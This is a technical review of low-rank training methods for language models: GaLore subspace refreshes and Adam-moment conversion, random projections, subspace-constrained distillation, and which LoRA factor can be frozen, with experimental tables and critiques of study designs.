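Thomas's explanation is that GaLore only needs to capture a large share of the gradient, and any subspace that contains the few strong directions, plus some from the flat tail, captures about the same share. In his 1-billion-parameter runs, 128 directions held 67% to 73% of the gradient's squared length throughout training.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because directions that hold most of the gradient may contribute little to learning, as the experiments of Song and colleagues showed for Hessian subspaces. The weaker directions evidently help here too. In a single-seed comparison, raising GaLore's rank r from 64 to 128 lowered perplexity from 29.8 to 27.9, even though 64 already exceeds the number of reproducible directions.

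Redrawing the subspace may itself be useful, because training then eventually reaches every direction. Take the loss ½‖w‖² with 768 weights, and suppose that between refreshes training removes all of w that lies in a 128-dimensional subspace. If the subspace never changes, the loss falls by about a sixth and then stops falling. If each refresh draws a new random subspace, the loss falls by about a sixth of its current value each time, reaching 16% of its starting value after ten refreshes and 1% after 25.

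### What a refresh does to Adam's memory

When GaLore replaces the coordinates of its subspace, it keeps Adam's averages unchanged, even though they were computed in the old coordinates. Suppose the second moments, Adam's averages of the squared gradient, are 1 and 0.01 for two directions, and the new coordinates swap those directions. Adam then divides the larger gradient by 0.1 (the square root of 0.01) instead of 1, so that step is ten times too large and the other is ten times too small.

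How long such an error lasts depends on β₂, the factor that multiplies the old second moment at each step. With a refresh every 160 steps, 85% of the old value remains at the next refresh if β₂ is the usual 0.999, but only 20% remains if it is 0.99. The average of the gradient usually reflects mostly the last ten or so steps, so errors in it fade quickly.

A better remedy is to convert the averages to the new coordinates. If U_old and U_new contain the old and new directions, let R = U_newᵀU_old. The first moments m, Adam's averages of the gradient, become Rm. If the old coordinates are uncorrelated, the second moments v become

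new vᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ² vⱼ.

The LDAdam optimizer converts both averages this way. It also uses error feedback, which adds what the projection discarded back into later updates. Conversion can preserve only what the two subspaces share, which was about 30% for Pythia-160M by the uncorrected count.

Thomas compared the remedies by training a model with the Pythia-1B architecture from scratch on WikiText for 40,000 steps, with r = 128, T = 160 and three random seeds. The table gives the final perplexity.

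| Averages at a refresh | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over unchanged (GaLore) | 22.07 | 19.28 |
| Converted, with error feedback (LDAdam) | 18.73 | 16.92 |

Each change helped, and combining them worked best. The experiment does not separate the effects of conversion and error feedback, so it is unclear how much of LDAdam's advantage comes from the new coordinates.

The evidence that refreshes cause the benefit of a lower β₂ is also incomplete. Ordinary Adam, which has no refreshes, did better with β₂ = 0.999 (97.9, against 118.0 with the lower value). But that comparison used one seed and only 14,400 steps, and the lower β₂ did not help GaLore in runs of 10,000 to 20,000 steps either. LDAdam did benefit from a lower β₂ after 10,000 steps, which supports Thomas's explanation.

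Trying to keep the subspace fixed did not help. Thomas computed the directions from running averages of GGᵀ with windows of up to about 10,000 steps, and the final perplexity stayed between 21.0 and 21.4, with one seed per setting. He reports that even with the longest window, the subspace moved by 84% of the maximum distance at each refresh. That is surprisingly far, since only about 1.6% of the average is new at each refresh, and it may be an overestimate, like his other distances for models of this size. An error in this distance would not affect the perplexities.

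### Earlier reports of a stable subspace

Thomas gives three reasons why others found the subspace to be stable. Some looked at the distribution of principal angles, where many angles can be small even when the rest are close to 90 degrees and dominate the distance. Others tracked the subspace with an algorithm that, like SubTrack++, updates its estimate slowly by design. A third group compared singular vectors directly, without correcting for their arbitrary signs.

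The second reason is convincing. The first depends partly on how the result is summarized, since a subspace in which one third of the directions persist is partly stable. The third reason would have the opposite effect, because arbitrary signs make the directions appear to move more than they do.

The strongest contrary report, which his reply does not cover, is *Breaking the Frozen Subspace*. In it, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the dominant subspace "stops changing during pretraining". They consider this a drawback of GaLore because it confines the updates to similar subspaces, and they propose sampling the directions instead. *Q-GaLore* also found that the subspaces of some layers converge early in training.

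Differences in batch size, layer and distance measure could account for part of the disagreement. A same-step control at the batch size used by Zhang and colleagues would show how much of the stability they report exceeds chance, and how much of the movement Thomas reports is noise. Both diagnoses are reasons not to always take the top r directions. If those directions are frozen, GaLore neglects the others, and if they are mostly noise, computing them precisely wastes effort.

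### Random and fixed projections

*Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* gives a counterexample in which GaLore fails to converge, and proves that it does converge if the batches are large enough or the noise is equal in all directions. To see how noise can prevent convergence, suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 matrix is diagonal, with a first entry of +10 or −10 at random and a second entry that is always 1. With r = 1, GaLore always picks the first row, where the gradient averages to zero, and never trains the second. The paper proposes GoLore, which uses random projections and would train both rows.

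*Random but Right* also replaces the top directions with random ones, arguing that many subspaces are almost equally good and that much of the gradient lies outside the core subspace. Its algorithms also recover some of the discarded gradient, so their results do not test random directions alone. According to Thomas, both papers report training at least as good as GaLore's, while *GaLore 2* (2025) found that purely random projections reduced quality. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) found that the choice of random distribution mattered. Its method keeps each random subspace for several steps, and in fine-tuning tests an optimized distribution often gave better accuracy than standard low-rank methods.

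When random projections work well, it cannot be because they capture a large share of the gradient. A random choice of 128 out of 2,048 directions captures about 6% of the squared gradient on average, compared with roughly 70% for GaLore.

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, went further and confined some of the weights themselves to a small subspace. To split a model across computers with slow connections, they forced the matrices that write each layer's output to use the same 40 directions, initially chosen at random. That is 1% of the directions in their base model, which has a width of 4,096. They found that a fixed subspace worked surprisingly well, and that letting it drift slightly every 500 steps worked better. A 640-million-parameter model trained this way on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 without the constraint.

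Ramasinghe and colleagues confined only part of the transformer to the 40 directions, so their result does not show that a whole transformer can learn in 1% of its directions. They left the query, key and value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix and the final layer free, and the token embeddings kept a fixed high-rank part. Performance suffered when they also confined the embeddings to the 40 directions.

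### Freezing the directions of a distillation run

A subspace learned early in training can also suffice for the rest of a run. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the model generates answers and a stronger model, here Qwen3-32B, provides a training signal for every token. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers.

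About 20% of the way through each run, they computed the top 16 right singular vectors, V₁₆, of the total change in each weight matrix so far. From then on they replaced every gradient g with gV₁₆V₁₆ᵀ, which removes everything outside those 16 input directions. On a mathematics competition benchmark, distillation continued essentially as well as without the constraint, while supervised fine-tuning got worse. A comparison across five reasoning benchmarks showed the same pattern.

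Shen and colleagues' test may not have kept the updates at rank 16. They describe projecting only the gradients, which limits the information that reaches Adam, but Adam then rescales each entry separately and can move the update out of the subspace. For example, if the subspace contains only the direction (1, 0.1), an Adam step that equalizes the two entries points along (1, 1), about 39 degrees away. Ramasinghe and colleagues avoid this problem by using a single scale for each row, and GaLore does so by running Adam inside the subspace.

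The two runs also differed in much more than their objective:

| | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The fine-tuned model | The pretrained base model |
| Steps | 299 | About 5,375 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, falling to 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps before the projection | About 60 | About 1,075 |

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less per step, so supervised fine-tuning could move the weights about 100 times as far as distillation could. Fine-tuning also had more to learn, since distillation started from the fine-tuned model. Shen and colleagues chose 16 directions to suit distillation, whose total change had an effective rank slightly above 16 at that point. The effective rank under supervised fine-tuning kept growing. The experiment shows that this distillation run could continue in directions found early, but it doesn't show that the objective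 explains the difference between the methods. A fairer test would give both methods the same starting model, prompts, learning rate and number of steps.

Some of their other experiments do isolate the objective. The effective rank hardly changed when they dropped up to 75% of the tokens from the distillation signal or trained on answers written by the teacher, but it changed when they replaced most of the signal with a reward for correct answers. They did not repeat the projection test on these variants, and two runs can have the same effective rank but use different directions.

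These results are compatible with Thomas's because the two papers study different subspaces. Thomas compares gradients from single batches, whereas V₁₆ comes from the sum of about 60 distillation updates, in which much of the batch noise cancels. The sum also resembles later sums because they include the same updates. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have this overlap too, but their directions approached their final ones more gradually, so the overlap can't fully explain the distillation result.

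In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) fixed the direction of the weight change 10% of the way through a distillation run. Without further training, they scaled up the change in each module to the size it reached by the end of the full run. This recovered about 80% of the final reasoning performance. The share of the improvement recovered could be lower, because the starting model already solves some problems. For example, if the starting model scored half as well as the final model, 80% of the final score would be 60% of the gain.

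## Which half of a low-rank adapter can be frozen?

LoRA makes it possible to freeze directions chosen before training. Freezing A fixes the input directions that the update BA responds to, and freezing B fixes the output directions it can change. In a square layer, freezing either factor halves the number of trained parameters, but freezing A usually reduces accuracy less than freezing B.

### Why B moves first

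For an input x, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Leaving out LoRA's constant multiplier, the chain rule gives

gradient for B = g(Ax)ᵀ,  gradient for A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ,

summed over the batch. B starts at zero, so A has no gradient at the first step and only B moves. This is the two-weight network f = au in matrix form, with B in the role of a and A in the role of u. Under gradient flow AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant, just as u² − a² does.

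From the second step on, A also moves. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple estimate of how long A stays near its initial value: with Adam, the number of steps is about A's initial scale divided by its learning rate. In a layer of width 4,096, A's entries start with a size of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, which gives about 160 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001.

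A can affect the output much sooner than that. Suppose every step uses the same input x, with standard normal entries. Adam moves all 4,096 entries in a row of A according to the signs of x, so their effects add up and each entry of Ax changes by about 0.33 per step. The entries of Ax start at a size of about 1, so three steps can double them, even though the entries of A have changed by only 2% of their initial size. With varied inputs the changes partly cancel, so the delay is between three and 160 steps.

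### Should B have a higher learning rate?

In *LoRA+*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) argue that equal learning rates waste one of the factors in a wide network. Their simplest model is f(x) = b(a·x), where b is a single number and a has n weights. The entries of x are of order 1, so ‖x‖² is of order n. If e = f − y is the error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output by

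- −ηb²‖x‖²e from moving a alone,
- −η(a·x)²e from moving b alone,
- and a smaller or similar amount from the product of the two changes.

They call training efficient if moving a and moving b each change the output by order 1 at any width, while the output itself stays of order 1. If a and b share a learning rate η, these conditions require η to be of order 1/√n. But b starts at zero, so after any fixed number of steps at that rate, b and the output are still only of order 1/√n, and no shared rate works. The conditions can be met with a rate of order 1/n for a and of order 1 for b, and a less rigorous argument extends this ratio to Adam and general networks. The lower rate for a compensates for the way n small changes, all aligned with x, add up, so a still trains and is not frozen.

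At realistic widths, the problem is milder than in the limit. With n = 4,096, a target of 1, a·x = 1 at the start and a shared learning rate of 1/64, b and a·x both nearly double at each step after the first, and the output reaches 0.72 after four steps. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the width.

In experiments, the best learning rate for B was also usually higher than the best rate for A, but by a factor much smaller than n. For RoBERTa, the best ratio of B's rate to A's was about 16 when B was initialized randomly and 4 to 8 when A was. For Llama-7B it was 2 to 4, although Llama-7B is about five times as wide as RoBERTa-base. Unequal rates raised Llama-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 1.3 points. On an easier task, equal rates were nearly optimal.

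Later results are mixed. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) shows that a BERT model converges faster on sentence similarity when A and B have unequal learning rates. Thinking Machines could not improve on the standard settings, which include equal rates. Their analysis shows that raising B's rate while holding the initial speed of learning fixed amounts to making A change more slowly.

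In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) analyse sign descent when the rank r grows with the width n. They conclude that, with the usual initialisation, A's share of each update shrinks like 1/√r, so the adapter behaves increasingly as if A were frozen at its random initial values. Their own scaling rules make this reading doubtful, because A's latest step can contribute little even after A has moved far from those values. With a constant multiplier, the entries of Ax grow to order √(n/r), which is 16 times their initial size for n = 4,096 and r = 16, so most of Ax then comes from training.

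The conclusion is safer for the opposite start, with B random and A zero, because the updates to B then contribute a fraction of about r/n, or 0.4% for the same sizes. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) also finds that a random A allows larger learning rates than a random B. But even if B changes slowly, its updates can matter by the end of training. Zhu and colleagues trained BART-large to summarize news articles, starting from a random B and a zero A, and it scored 43.80 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. It scored 42.37 when they froze B at its random start and doubled the rank to keep the number of trained parameters equal.

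### Why a random A may be enough

Zhu and colleagues use linear regression to explain why the two factors differ. Suppose fine-tuning should change a layer's output by Δx, where x is the layer's input. If A is frozen at a random matrix Q, the best B predicts Δx from the r numbers in Qx. B can undo Q's mixing, so the result is good if Qx retains enough information about x. If B is frozen at a random matrix U with perpendicular unit columns, the best A is UᵀΔ, but no choice of A lets the adapter change the output outside the r directions given by U's columns.

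The table gives the average share of the squared error that each version removes in a layer of width 1,000, with r = 10.

| Inputs spread evenly over | Random A, frozen | Random B, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 directions | 1% | 1% |
| 100 directions | 10% | 1% |
| 10 directions | 100% | 1% |

The advantage of freezing A therefore depends on redundant inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that when U and Q are random and the width is much larger than the rank, freezing A is, with high probability, at least as good as freezing B.

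They also bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity proportional to the square root of the number of trained parameters. In square layers, training only B lowers this bound by a factor of √2, or allows twice the rank for the same bound. Training only A has the same benefit, so the bound supports freezing one factor but gives no reason to freeze A rather than B.

In their experiments, freezing A generally beat freezing B, but it did not always match training both. On the summarization task, freezing a random A scored 42.91 at r = 16, compared with 42.37 for freezing B and 43.78 for training both factors at r = 8. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 46.5 with a frozen A at r = 64 and 44.8 with ordinary LoRA at r = 32. When image classifiers were tested on visual styles absent from the training data, freezing A beat freezing B by 3 to 6 points on all three datasets. Ordinary LoRA was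 best on one of these datasets and clearly worse than a frozen A on the other two.

### Freezing each factor in turn

Newer methods freeze a factor at singular vectors of the pretrained matrix W0 instead of random values. MiCA freezes B at output directions with the smallest singular values, and PiCa freezes A at input directions with the largest. The two methods therefore differ in both the frozen factor and the choice of directions. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, 2026) separates these choices by testing all four combinations, with the trainable factor starting at zero.

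They chose the learning rate separately for each combination, from at least six candidates scored on validation data, then trained with eight new seeds. Their main evidence is a format task in which Llama-3.2-1B must rewrite the names from a sentence in a fixed JSON structure. The score depends only on the structure, not on whether the names are right. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy at rank 2. The adapter with both factors trained has about as many parameters as the ones with B frozen.

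| | Format task | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 42.2% |
| B frozen, largest singular values | 65.0% | 44.7% |
| B frozen, smallest singular values | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| A frozen, largest singular values | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| A frozen, smallest singular values | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Both trained | 80.1% | 55.0% |

On the format task, freezing A instead of B raises accuracy by 12 to 20 points, while changing the singular directions shifts it by 1 to 7 points. On OpenBookQA, the adapters with B frozen hardly improve on the original model.

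The number of trainable parameters does not explain the gap between freezing A and freezing B. Freezing A does leave more parameters to train in these models, because some layers have more outputs than inputs. But when Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth adapted only square matrices on OpenBookQA, freezing A still scored 7.9 points higher. On the format task, it scored 3 to 14 points higher even when the adapter with B frozen had 9% to 30% more parameters. The gap also remained when they froze A at random values and, on OpenBookQA, when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent. With two 7-billion-parameter models, the gap on OpenBookQA was 11 to 13 points.

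On the format task, training the adapters with B frozen for 16 times as many steps brought their training loss down to 0.001, but they were still 11 and 16 points behind on test data. This is hard to reconcile with the regression argument, in which a frozen B does worse because it cannot produce the required outputs. These adapters could produce them on the training examples but generalized worse. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth also used the regression analysis to predict the size of the gap in 40 configurations, and the predictions correlated negatively with the results (−0.36).

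LoRA+ helps little in this comparison. An adapter trained with a higher learning rate for B beat one with A frozen by 3.0 points on the format task, but the matched adapter with equal rates beat it by nearly the same margin.

### Where the advantage shrinks

The next table gives the advantage of freezing A over freezing B in percentage points, averaged over the two sets of singular directions.

| Rank | Format task | OpenBookQA |
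|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Up to rank 8, freezing A gave better results than freezing B in all 16 comparisons, and 15 of these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests that Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth added after seeing the results. At ranks 32 and 64, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero. On OpenBookQA above rank 8, the choice of singular directions mattered more than the choice of factor, and directions with the largest singular values gave better results.

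Results on OpenBookQA also depend on the length of training, which was only 49 steps in the main experiment. With four times as many steps, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 46.7% with A frozen at the largest singular values, and rose from 44.7% to 48.5% with B frozen instead. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suspect overfitting but did not test for it. On a mixture of eight commonsense tasks, the advantage at rank 2 was only 1 to 2 points.

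Freezing A can do more damage outside the task. It caused more forgetting on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, in 4 of 16 tests and less in none. After OpenBookQA training at rank 16, perplexity on WikiText rose by 132% and 234% with A frozen, compared with 26% and 33% with B frozen. Part of this difference may come from the chosen learning rates or from the adapters with A frozen learning the task better. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy on a format task, freezing A caused less forgetting on WikiText. The format skill also transferred badly to sentences with exactly two names, which were absent from the training data. On these, the adapter with A frozen at the largest singular values scored 5%, while its counterpart with B frozen scored 34%.

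Freezing A saves little memory. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at rank 8, it reduced peak memory only from 4.59 to 4.56 GiB compared with training both factors, because the pretrained model takes up most of the memory.

### What a frozen B lacks

To find out what limits a frozen B, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth first trained ordinary LoRA adapters and averaged their updates over eight seeds. They took the leading output directions U_L of this average and froze B at

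cU_L + √(1 − c²)U_⊥,

where U_⊥ is a random set of directions perpendicular to U_L. The squared cosine c² controls how much the frozen B overlaps with the learned directions. The next table shows how much of the accuracy gap at rank 2 this closed, where the gap runs from a B frozen at the largest singular values to an adapter with both factors trained.

| c² | OpenBookQA | Format task |
|---|---|---|
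| 0 | 18% | 8% |
| ¼ | 91% | 87% |
| ½ | 99% | 89% |
| 1 | 113% | 97% |

A squared cosine of ¼ means that each frozen direction is 60 degrees away from the learned one. In the regression model, such a B would remove only a quarter of the squared error that the learned directions remove. But A can compensate by growing. To add one unit along a learned direction, the adapter adds two units along the frozen one, which also adds 1.7 units in an unrelated direction. Squared error at the layer's output includes that side effect in full, whereas the later layers of a real network may be largely insensitive to it. This could be one reason the regression analysis predicts the gap so poorly.

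U_L comes from adapters already trained on the task, so the result does not provide a better way to choose a frozen B before training. The singular vectors of W0 are a poor substitute for U_L. On OpenBookQA, their mean squared cosine with the main learned output direction was about 0.01 or less.

Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suggest that the output directions an adapter needs change more during training than the input directions do, and that a frozen B, unlike a trained one, could not follow these changes. For one ordinary LoRA run per task, they measured the subspace overlap, corrected for chance, between the leading gradient directions at the first and last steps. On OpenBookQA the overlap was 0.415 on the input side and 0.108 on the output side. On the format task it was 0.190 and 0.059. Two halves of the same batch on OpenBookQA had overlaps of 0.946 on the input side and 0.832 on the output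 side, so sampling noise at the first step is too small to account for these drops.

The explanation remains open because persistent input directions do not seem to be what makes a frozen A work. A random A has no special overlap with those directions, yet beats a frozen B. On OpenBookQA, moving a frozen A closer to the learned input directions did not detectably improve accuracy. On the format task, using the final learned directions raised accuracy by 3.9 points over using the largest singular values. If input directions barely changed, those of the first gradient should have done nearly as well, but they gained only 1.0 point, with an uncertainty of more than 2 points either way.

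A frozen A does need to capture directions in which the inputs have sizable components. If Ax is close to zero, so are the adapter's output and the gradient for B. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth tested this by freezing A at the directions in which the inputs varied least. On the format task, this adapter scored 15 points below one with B frozen at the largest singular values. Two of its eight runs collapsed to 16% and 20%, and the other six averaged about 60%, below the 65% for a frozen B. On OpenBookQA, the same choice of A gained 3.9 points over the original model, and they detected no reversal.

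### Freezing B's directions after a warm-up

If useful output directions become clear only during training, one can freeze them later. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) first train both factors normally. They then write B as UC, where U has perpendicular unit columns that span the same directions as B, and freeze U while C and A continue to train. The switch itself leaves the model's function unchanged, and B can still change within the directions spanned by U.

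They tried two schedules with 400 steps in total on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

| Steps before and after freezing U | Qwen, at the switch | Qwen, at the end | Llama, at the switch | Llama, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 300 | 37% | 31% | 51% | 55% |
| 300 + 100 | 52% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

After 100 steps, the output directions were good enough to represent what the adapter had learned so far but not what it still had to learn. This fits the idea that they keep changing early in training. Freezing them after 300 steps did no visible harm, but most of the improvement had already happened by then. Each figure averages only two seeds.

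Sato and colleagues also switched the same partly trained adapters to other sets of output directions. On GSM8K, Qwen finished at 57% with its own learned directions and at 32% with random ones, the same accuracy it had before any fine-tuning. This comparison exaggerates how much the directions matter for later learning, because the switch to random directions probably erased most of what the warm-up had learned. In a related test on a fully trained adapter, projecting B onto random directions kept only 0.6% of its squared size. A fairer control would keep the warm-up's update as a fixed matrix and restrict only the later changes to random directions.
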